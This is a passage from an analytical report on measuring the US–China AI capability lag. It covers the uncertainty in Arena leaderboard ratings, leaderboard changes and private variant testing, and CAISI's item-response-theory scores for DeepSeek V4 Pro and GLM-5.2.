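CodeSOTA gives both Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed a 95 percent margin of ±6 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of 6² + 6², or 8.5 points. The errors are not quite independent, because both ratings come from the same fit, but the approximation is good enough here.

When the lag is a gap divided by a speed, the relative errors combine in the same way:

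(error of lag / lag)² ≈ (error of gap / gap)² + (error of speed / speed)²

The gap has a margin of 21 percent. Over the periods of a year or more in the table, the speed ranges from 4.5 to 7.5 points a month, or 6 points with a margin of 25 percent. Dividing the gap by the speed gives a lag of 6.7 months. Combining the two margins as the square root of the sum of their squares gives 33 percent, or 2.2 months either way.

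That range should not be symmetrical. The lag is the gap divided by the speed, so lowering the speed lengthens the lag by more than raising it by the same amount shortens it. The smallest plausible gap and the highest speed give a lag of 31.5/7.5, or 4.2 months. The largest gap and the lowest speed give 48.5/4.5, or 10.8 months. The estimate for March 2026 is therefore about seven months, and possibly anything from four to eleven.

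Even this range of speeds comes from a handful of chosen periods. The 95 percent interval for the slope of the US trend line is far wider, from about 0.2 to 9.5 points a month, because seven models rising in uneven jumps give a poor estimate of a slope. Dividing 40 by those speeds gives a lag of between four months and more than sixteen years. The upper figure is not credible, because the interval treats the jumps as random scatter around a straight line. But the interval's width shows that a year of record models is too little data to estimate the speed precisely, so it can't justify quoting a lag to a tenth of a month.

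The estimate from neighbouring models depends on whether the models around Dola-Seed are in the right order, not on the rating of Opus 4.6 or any speed of progress. GPT-5.1 is 7 points below Dola-Seed, with a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference, so there is roughly a 3 percent chance that GPT-5.1 is really the stronger model, which would lengthen the lag by five days. There is a below 1 percent chance that Sonnet 4.5 is really stronger than Dola-Seed, which would add a month and a half. Among the models rated above Dola-Seed, Gemini 3 Pro is 24 points ahead and came out a day after Grok 4.1 Thinking, so an error in Grok's position would hardly change the estimate.

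The lag therefore stays at about four and a half months after allowing for random error in the votes. This is the best of the three estimates for March because it measures what the backward lag is supposed to measure, and because the cluster of US releases in November 2025 makes it unusually firm. The margins of error cover only random error, not any systematic advantage that the arena gives to some models. The largest remaining uncertainty is the date of the export. If it dates from 1 March instead of 31 March, the lag is 3.4 months.

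### When the frontier stands still

On Arena's November 2026 board, the top US rating barely moved for a long stretch. The board's single fit puts Opus 4.6 (February) at 1,503 points, Claude Fable 5 (June) at 1,504 and Claude Opus 5.5 (September) at 1,507. That is a rise of 4 points in seven and a half months, or about half a point a month. At that rate, a 40-point gap converts to 75 months, more than six years.

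Google then released two stronger models. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon, with 1,520 points, to its text leaderboard around the end of September, and Gemini 4 Carbon, with 1,527, in October. From Opus 4.6 to Carbon, the top US score rose by 2.8 points a month. At that rate, the same 40-point gap converts to 14 months. The estimated lag fell by five years because the US had pulled further ahead, so it can't be a sensible measure of how far behind Chinese models are.

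The lag in months is the rating gap divided by the number of points the US frontier gains per month. As that speed approaches zero, the lag calculated from any fixed gap grows without limit, and if the frontier's rating falls, the lag comes out negative. If the US frontier has gained less over the chosen period than the margin of error on its ratings, the division gives no usable answer, and it is better to report the gap in points.

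A flat frontier also makes the other methods less reliable. When the trend line is nearly horizontal, a small error in score becomes a large error in time. When a model is dated by its nearest US neighbours, a few points can change the estimated lag by months. On the November board, a Chinese model with 1,503 points would match Opus 4.6 and be nine and a half months behind, while one with 1,508 would have passed every US model up to Opus 5.5 and be less than two months behind. That five-point difference is within the margin of error for a recently added model. In such a case, the result is the range between the two neighbours, which a single interpolated number would hide.

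### The day of measurement

Because the backward lag keeps growing until a better Chinese model comes out, a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw.

The next table uses a rating of 1,487 for Kimi K3, the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena's board of 22 October 2026. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* listing (2026) reproduces the board.

| Measuring date | Best Chinese model | First US model at that level | Lag in months |
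|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Alibaba's best, 1,433 | GPT-4.5 Preview, February 2025 | 9.2 |
| Mid-February 2026, release of Dola-Seed | Dola-Seed, 1,462 | Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 2.9 |
| 31 March 2026 | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, 1,464 | Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.4 |
| 16 July 2026, release of Kimi K3 | Kimi K3, 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.3 |
| 22 November 2026 | Kimi K3, 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 9.5 |

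The lag fell from over nine months to under three in ten weeks. US scores had stayed around 1,450 for most of 2025, and a few Chinese models released in the winter passed that level. Nothing suggests that Chinese developers did six months' worth of extra work in those ten weeks.

The row for 31 March shows that a new Chinese record doesn't always lower the lag. Qwen3.5-Max-Preview scored 2 points higher than Dola-Seed, a difference well within the margin of error, and no US record fell between the two scores. Grok 4.1 Thinking was therefore still the first US model at that level, so the lag kept growing.

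The last two rows depend on a one-point difference between Kimi K3, which had 1,487 points in October, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had 1,486 in March. A difference that small between separate fits is meaningless. If the two models are level, the lag was 7.9 months when Kimi K3 came out and 12.1 months on 22 November, so the figure of 9.5 months is the lower of two defensible ones. A later Chinese model on the November board would not reduce it, because none of the top fifteen models is Chinese and the fifteenth, with 1,493 points, is below Opus 4.6.

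Gemini 4 Carbon leads Kimi K3 by about 40 points, the same margin by which Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed in March. Voters would choose the US model's answer at the same rate in both cases. Yet the backward lag was 4.4 months at the end of March and at least 9.5 months in November.

Averaging the lag over time smooths out its rise between Chinese record models and its drop when a new one appears. Suppose Chinese developers release a record model every T months, and each one is L months behind on the day it appears. The lag runs from L to L + T, and its average is L + T/2. Kimi K3 has been the best Chinese model for 4.2 months, during which the lag rose from 5.3 to 9.5 months, so the average is 7.4 months. Epoch AI publishes this kind of average over several years, using its own rule for matching models.

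The current lag, given with its date, is the将 figure to use for how old the best Chinese model's abilities are today. The average lag is better for comparing one year with another, because it doesn't depend on which day the analyst chose. The lag at release is the fairest measure of what a developer has achieved. It is also the figure people quote most, because they ask how far behind China is whenever a strong Chinese model comes out, so news coverage will tend to understate the lag on an ordinary day.

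Comparing lags measured at different times after a Chinese release can create a false trend. The lag was 4.4 months in March and 9.5 in November, but the March figure comes six weeks after a Chinese release and the November figure four months after. On the day each model came out, the lag was 2.9 months for Dola-Seed and 5.3 for Kimi K3. By that comparison, China fell about two and a half months further behind on the arena in 2026, or five if Gemini 3 Pro counts as Kimi K3's equal.

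## How changes in the arena move the estimate

Arena's text ratings put Kimi K3 about five months behind the US frontier on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced it. On Arena's web development leaderboard, it ranked ahead of every US model, as scaling01 noted a day later. Both results came from public votes, but on different prompts.

Arena runs many leaderboards and often changes how it computes them, so a lag estimated from its scores depends on which leaderboard someone used and when. On the text leaderboard, the US frontier gained 4.5 to 7.5 points a month over roughly the year to March 2026. If the lag is calculated as the score gap divided by that monthly gain, a 10-point change in one country's score changes the lag by 1.3 to 2.2 months.

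### Rescaling and refitting

The biggest single jump came in May 2025, when scores rose by 59.2 points. Lambert and Brand correct for it. The gap on any one leaderboard stayed about the same, because both countries' scores rose. But a Chinese model rated after the jump would look about a year more advanced than it was if compared with US scores from before it.

Each refit also causes smaller shifts. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena set its scale by fixing one old open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scoring all the others relative to it. If new votes make Mixtral look three points weaker relative to the other models, they each gain three points without having changed.

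Arena also changes which past votes it counts. In January 2026 it rebuilt its data pipeline and applied its vote filters more consistently. This changed the text rankings little, but could shift models with few votes more. In May 2026 Arena began adding older votes from converted one-model chats and warned that scores would shift slightly. The 39-point gap of March 2026 comes from a board without those votes, so the gap between the same two models may differ on a later board.

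### Style control on or off

Turning style control on or off can change the gap because it affects models differently. When LMSYS introduced the adjustment, it reported the effects mostly as changes in rank. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose to third, according to Arena. Both models are American, so these results don't show whether style control favors US or Chinese models.

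Suppose the best Chinese model's answers were, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation longer than its US rival's. By LMSYS's 2024 estimate of how length affects votes, turning style control off would then have raised the Chinese model's score by about 11 points relative to its rival's. The gap would have been 28 points instead of 39, and the lag 1.5 to 2.4 months shorter. If the US model's answers were longer by the same margin, the lag would grow by the same amount.

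The style adjustment also differs between leaderboards. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings for its search leaderboard because it found that style affects votes differently there. The adjustment may therefore explain part of any difference between the lags on the text and search leaderboards.

### Categories and the mix of prompts

Arena publishes separate ratings for categories of text prompts, such as coding, individual languages and hard prompts (about a third of all prompts). A harder category usually spreads the ratings further apart, but this alone doesn't change the lag. If every difference between models doubled, a gap of 40 points would become 80 and the US frontier's monthly gain would rise from 6 points to 12, so the lag would still be 6.7 months. The lag changes only if one country's models do relatively better on that kind of prompt.

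The overall text rating combines all these categories in proportions that change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Chinese prompts made up 5 to 7 percent in 2023, reached 16.4 percent in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2 percent by January 2025.

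As an invented example, suppose the best Chinese model leads by 20 points on Chinese prompts and trails by 45 on all others. If the share of Chinese prompts rose from 6 to 16 percent, it would trail by about 35 points overall instead of about 41. That would shorten the estimated lag by roughly a month, although neither model had changed.

Arena also changes its categories. In October 2025 it narrowed its coding category to exclude prompts that only looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes too. An estimate of the coding lag on a given day may therefore differ depending on whether it was calculated before or after the change.

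### Web development, where the lag almost vanished

The estimate can change a lot depending on the leaderboard category. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was second on the web-development leaderboard with 1,593 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,654, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.2 was ahead of every version of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5.

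The 61-point gap was larger than the 39-point gap on the text leaderboard in March. Voters would prefer Fable 5's page to GLM-5.2's in about 59 percent of decided votes, according to the formula. But the backward lag was only a week, because Fable 5 was the only US model that had reached GLM-5.2's level. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June, and Arena listed GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

A month later, the text leaderboard showed a smaller gap and a longer lag. Kimi K3's 1,487 points were only about 17 below Fable 5's rating, but US models had been at K3's level since at least February, a lag of over five months. The earlier 61-point gap had gone with a lag of one week. Dividing those 61 points by the text leaderboard's speed would have given a lag of 8 to 14 months, which is another reason to take the speed from the same leaderboard as the gap.

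When Kimi K3 took first place in July, the backward lag became undefined because no US model had yet reached K3's score. The forward lag could now be measured instead of forecast. Moonshot had passed Fable 5 on this leaderboard 37 days after Fable 5's launch. The US then trailed until one of its models retook first place.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June, soon after its launch, and on 12 July Arena recalculated the model's coding score using only votes cast on or after 1 July. Fable 5's June score of 1,654, which put it 61 points ahead of GLM-5.2, therefore came from votes that Arena later set aside. The size of that gap is doubtful, but the short lag doesn't depend on it, because GLM-5.2 was ahead of the older US models in any case.

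Chinese developers probably are strong in this field. Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 specifically for long coding tasks, and scaling01 also judges K3's coding comparable to that of current US models based on other tests. But people voting on web pages can see at once whether a page looks good and works, while they learn much less about whether the code is secure or easy to maintain. The result is useful for choosing a model to build web pages, but it is weak evidence about mathematics, hacking or research.

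The leaderboard's tasks have also changed. Instructions reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison show that early in 2025 models had to write a single interactive component with all its code in one file. Arena moved the leaderboard to a new system, Code Arena, in November 2025. In February 2026 it split the rankings between single web documents and applications with many files, and in July it added a leaderboard for complete applications. A trend line across all these versions would mix results from different tasks.

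### Models that no longer get votes

The backward lag depends on the ratings of older US models, many of which Arena stops showing to voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena's September 2025 policy allows it to retire a model when the same developer has a newer one in the series, so the former US record holders needed to date the lag are likely candidates for retirement.

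A retired model's rating is based on the opponents and prompts it faced while it was active. If the prompts stay the same, that rating can still be compared with newer models' ratings, because the fit links old and new models through shared opponents. If the prompts change, the old and new ratings measure performance on different tests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation of four models and two kinds of task to demonstrate the problem. Model B beats model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. The first thousand battles mostly use the first kind of task, and the next thousand shift to the second. If D is retired halfway through, it misses the later battles, where it would do better, so its final rank is too low. The order of the other models changes too. Because the win rates are invented, the simulation shows that retirement can distort a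 ranking but doesn't measure how much it has distorted Arena's.

Changes in the arena probably make the estimated US-China lag too long. Newer votes include more long, hard and coding prompts, on which older models probably do worse than their ratings imply. If an old US model's rating is too high, it can appear to have reached the Chinese model's level when it hadn't, which dates the match too early. When two models are nearly tied, as Kimi K3 and Gemini 3 Pro are, a small rating error can change which US model is the match.

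Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It gives extra weight to rarely shown models, so their old votes count for more, but those votes can't measure how an old model would do on today's prompts.

### Early scores and the best of many variants

At the 1,000-vote minimum for a public score, the margin of error is about 22 points either way, which is equivalent to three to five months on the text leaderboard. Claims about a new Chinese model tend to appear when it has few votes and its rating is therefore least certain.

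Chance of this kind averages out over many models if each company submits one version and keeps the result. It stops averaging out when a company tests several versions privately and publishes only the best. Suppose a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,460, and each gets 1,000 votes. The scores scatter around 1,460 with a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of them will on average be:

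| Copies tested | Best score, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,460 |
| 2 | 1,466 |
| 10 | 1,477 |
| 27 | 1,482 |
| 50 | 1,485 |

The extra points come entirely from luck, so they shrink as new votes come in. If the best of ten copies gets 4,000 more votes and Arena pools them with the first 1,000, its expected score falls from 1,477 to about 1,463.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain lasts. If the ten variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured score would be about 23 points above average. Around 10 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and the other 13 would be luck.

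*The Leaderboard Illusion* made this practice widely known. Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on the arena, led the study, together with academics from several universities. It draws on about two million battles and covers January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers looked for anonymous models in battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They argue that only some companies knew they could do this.

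They also ran their own test. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point difference was about the same as the gap between the best US and Chinese models a year later.

In the best-known case, the Maverick version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place in April 2025, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta may have used a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. According to Stanford HAI, Meta disputes the criticism that it tuned special variants for the leaderboard. Stanford HAI's style-controlled ratings for March 2026 put Meta's best model at 1,335, which is 70 points below the top US model of February 2025. Maverick never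 took first place, so it did not move the US frontier, but a special version that took first place would move it even though customers could not use that version.

In its reply, Arena said that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also objected that the study's simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. That objection is fair, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The calculation behind the table gives 14 or 15 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. If only the US model had that advantage,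 it would add 1.5 to 2.4 months to the lag at first, and less later.

Arena's response is less convincing on the identical copies. It correctly points out that their margins of error overlap, which explains the 17-point gap. But private testing can raise a company's score because of that random variation, since the company can keep whichever copy happened to do better.

The dispute over who receives the arena's data may matter more in the long run. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9 percent, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to the study. But the 8.8 percent covers only models with fully open code and data. Adding the open-weight models brings the study's total to almost 39 percent, close to Arena's figure.

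To measure the effect of arena data, the Cohere team trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures. With no arena data, the model won 23.5 percent of comparisons with a Llama model on a set of arena prompts. With 70 percent arena data, it won 49.9 percent, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided these comparisons, so the gain is weak evidence about live ratings. Still, the gain equals about 200 rating points. If even a tenth of it carried over to the live arena, it would equal half of the rating gap between US and Chinese models.

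The companies that benefited most in the study were American, so private testing and data access probably both made the US lead on the arena look somewhat too large in 2025. This inference is uncertain because Chinese companies can also test variants and train on the votes that Arena releases.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. If the votes for a model date from before its release, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It did not adopt the study's two main proposals: publishing the score of every private variant and limiting the number of these variants, for example to three at a time. Its September 2025 policy explicitly allows developers to test several variants and to withdraw a model during testing. Arena shares the variants' results only with the developer. In the same month, LMArena (2025) started selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories,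 so some of the companies it ranks can also be its customers. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that any score is wrong.

### How many votes a ranking depends on

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model is first. They estimated how much each vote affects the difference between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and fitted the ratings again. In a set of 57,477 arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

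Removing 18 of 10,501 votes was enough to change first place on the web-development leaderboard. Rankings that allow for margins of error were more robust, but removing 29 votes still changed them in the main arena, and removing 160 changed them in web development.

These are worst cases, because the method searches for the most damaging votes. When Huang and colleagues removed 1 percent of votes at random, the main arena's top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and the web development arena's top model stayed first every time. Rankings are fragile mainly where scores are close together.

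A gap of 39 points is much harder to erase. If a model had won half of 5,000 decided votes against evenly matched opponents, someone would have to delete about 500 of those wins to lower its rating by 39 points, or somewhat fewer if they chose the most surprising ones. Careless voting would also barely change the estimated lag in months. If a tenth of all voters chose at random, the US model's share of decided votes would fall from 55.6 to 55.0 percent, and the gap from 39 to 35 points. Other gaps, including those between old and new US models, would shrink by a similar proportion too.

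A few votes can still change the estimated lag by determining which of several near-equal US models counts as the first to match the Chinese one.

### Checks before quoting a lag from the arena

- Save the whole board, with its date, category and style setting, and take both countries' scores from it.
- Read Arena's changelog for the period a trend covers. A text series needs a correction at May 2025, and a web-development series should not run across November 2025 without a break.
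- Make sure the newest Chinese model is on the board. Arena added Kimi K3.1 Pro to its agent and web-development leaderboards in October 2026, but its changelog records no text listing up to 26 October. A text lag based on K3 may therefore describe an older model than the best one available.
- Check that the listed version is the one customers can use, and treat preliminary scores as provisional. A margin of 10 points either way takes about 5,000 decided votes.
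- Move the Chinese score up and down by its margin of error. If a different US model becomes the first match, report the range of dates.
- See whether that US model has retired. If it has, repeat the calculation with the nearest US model that still gets votes.
- Calculate the lag with style control on and off, and for hard prompts and coding as well as all text. If the results differ by more than a month or two, give each with its category instead of averaging them.

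## Elo-style scores from test results: the US government's eight months

Arena votes show which answer people prefer, but not whether either model could have solved a hard problem. CAISI gives models tasks with checkable results and turns those results into scores on an Elo-style scale. It used these scores to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

### Models as students, tasks as questions

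CAISI's method adapts item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. If two students take different exams, their marks are hard to compare, because 50 percent on a hard exam may show more ability than 80 percent on an easy one. IRT addresses this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and individual tasks from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, as the questions.

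Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(model i solves task j) = σ(θ_i − δ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

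The evaluator starts with only a table of which model solved which task. A computer then searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain the table. As an invented example, suppose model A took only an easy test and solved 80 percent of it, while model B took only a hard test and solved 50 percent. Model C took both, solving 80 percent of the easy test and 20 percent of the hard one. If the tasks within each test are equally difficult, A and C are equally able because they scored the same on the easy test. On the hard test, B's odds of success are 1 to 1 and C's are 1 to 4, so B's odds are four times as high as C's. A would have the same odds as C, so B is the strongest model even though A scored a higher percentage.

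CAISI needs models like C because its trend covers several generations of models and includes results from older benchmarks as well as current ones.

Multiplying each ability by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding a constant gives Elo-style points. The constant can be any number because, as on the arena, only differences between scores are meaningful. A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of success by the square root of ten, or about three. In the example, B leads A by 241 points.

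Arena scores come from people voting between two models' answers, while CAISI's scores come from which tasks each model solves. A 200-point lead on the arena means that people prefer the leader's answer in 76 percent of decided votes. On CAISI's scale, the same lead means that the leader has three times the odds of solving any given task. The 39-point gap on the arena in March 2026 and the much larger CAISI gaps below therefore measure different things.

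### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, except on PortBench, which gives partial credit.

| Domain and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
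| Software: PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Elo-style score | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

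CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In SWE-Bench Verified, models fix real bugs in public software, and in PortBench, they rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used the IRT fit to estimate its score on the full set.

The eight-month figure comes from a larger fit, with 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, as well as the benchmarks within each domain.

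It also fixed how much work each model could do. On tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps, every model ran in the same simple agent program. The budget was a million "weighted tokens" per attempt for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

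An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so its total input can be very large. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct tokens, but has 5 million input tokens in total, counting repeats, uses 246,000 weighted tokens. Without a common limit, a model could score higher just because someone let it run longer.

### From 460 points to eight months

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 40 points, which puts the ratio between 11 and 18. How much this changes the chance of solving a task depends on how hard the task is.

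| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, according to the fit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Apart from the benchmark on which GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, no benchmark in CAISI's results shows an odds ratio near 14. The largest of the others is about 5, on the hacking puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and V4 Pro scored 32 percent. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty explains some of the difference. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90 percent chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 5 percent chance on the rest, for an average of 47.5 percent. With odds 14 times as high on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 71 percent, and the odds ratio between the averages would be less than 3. Averaging is a less convincing explanation for SWE-Bench Verified, where the ratio is only 1.5, so the single score probably overstates GPT-5.5's advantage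 at that kind of work.

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, eight months before the April evaluation. This gives a backward lag of eight months, calculated without the 460 points. CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's record models and reports that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, so the estimate doesn't depend on one pair of models.

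Random error has little effect on the estimated lag. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the US frontier gained about 460 points in less than nine months, or more than 50 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error corresponds to about half a month. But CAISI gives no exact score for GPT-5. If V4 Pro is slightly stronger than GPT-5, the first US model to match it came out later, and the lag is shorter.

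Older results allow a partial check on the match. In December 2025, CAISI published GPT-5's scores in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, and it used four of the same benchmarks again in its V4 Pro evaluation.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, as published in 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 91.9 | 97 |

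V4 Pro is ahead on all four. The comparison is not exact, because CAISI may have changed its settings or tested GPT-5 again since. But if the older scores are still roughly right, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests to come out level overall. CAISI names the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as the tests where V4 Pro falls behind US models. The eight-month estimate probably depends heavily on those three.

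### The rest of CAISI's series

CAISI has published four general evaluations of Chinese models, but only the one of V4 Pro states a lag in months.

| Published | Best Chinese model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks |
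| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5 (August 2025), about eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks, including tests of security and censorship. The gap was largest in software and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The December evaluation gives separate scores for eight benchmarks but no combined score. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40.0 percent and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent, but Kimi was slightly ahead on one of the two mathematics tests.

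Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so a match with a US model from December implies a lag of about six months, two months less than V4 Pro's. But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on every software, science and mathematics test in the July results. Its only clear lead was on the hacking puzzles, where it scored 39 percent against V4 Pro's 32. It is hard to see how such similar results could put GLM-5.2 level with a US model four months newer than the one V4 Pro matched, so the shorter lag may not mean that China gained two months.

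A change of tests may explain part of the difference. The July suite left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points, and so covered four domains instead of five. It also added ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The fit used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. When CAISI fitted hacking skills separately, GLM-5.2 scored similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

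In May, CAISI promised "in the near future" a fuller account of how it calculates the lag. The July assessment adds that the trend lines begin with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that CAISI counts as a reasoning model. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, but only on hacking, and still referred readers to earlier reports for the method. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes related techniques for estimating task difficulty, but it is not the promised account.

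### Tests that outsiders cannot run

Hacker News user ollin pointed out that V4 Pro did especially badly on two benchmarks that CAISI built, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. ollin thought this was probably because DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but also gave a less charitable reading, in which the US government reports that US models win on tests only it can run.

The complaint is partly wrong about the tests. CAISI's July assessment describes CTF-Archive as public and lists only PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 as held out from developers. The ARC tasks belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few outside parties may have seen them, so PortBench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI alone can run. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, but it also trails by 14 on the hacking puzzles and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, so the pattern would remain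 without PortBench.

CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That is a good answer to the charge that it dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it doesn't settle whether the choice of suite was neutral, since CAISI had known since September 2025 that Chinese models were weakest at software and hacking. A government's worry about those skills is also an innocent reason to test them.

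ollin's other concern was that an evaluator who overlooks bugs in its runs of some models can tilt the result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors. This shows that the model itself was working properly. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so reproducing it says little about whether CAISI's agent program suited V4 Pro on long tasks with tools.

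### Five domains in one number

Giving each domain equal weight affects the result. Among the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2 makes up a fifth of the total because it is the only test in its domain. The hacking puzzles make up another fifth and PortBench a tenth, so the three tests on which V4 Pro does worst carry half the weight. Each of the mathematics tests, on which it does best, carries a fifteenth. The older benchmarks in the full fit may dilute this effect somewhat.

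Plain averages give a rough idea of how much the weights matter. In a fit of this type, called a Rasch or 1PL model, the total score contains all the information about a test-taker's ability. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists this property among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. If every AI model takes the same tasks, the fit ranks them by their weighted share of tasks solved.

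| Weighting of the nine tests | Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Equal by domain, as CAISI does | 7.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Equal by benchmark | 4.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Software, science and mathematics only | 2.4 points | 9.3 points |

With the last weighting, V4 Pro comes close to Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old in April. These averages can't replace a new fit, but they suggest that the lag could be much shorter for someone who doesn't need a model for hacking or abstract puzzles. To defend its eight-month estimate, CAISI would have to argue that its five domains matter equally, which is a judgement about priorities.

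Rating models on a single ability also assumes that a model good at one thing is good at the others. Decent evidence supports this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one dominant factor across 19 models, but almost no correlation between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work that identified three separable abilities.

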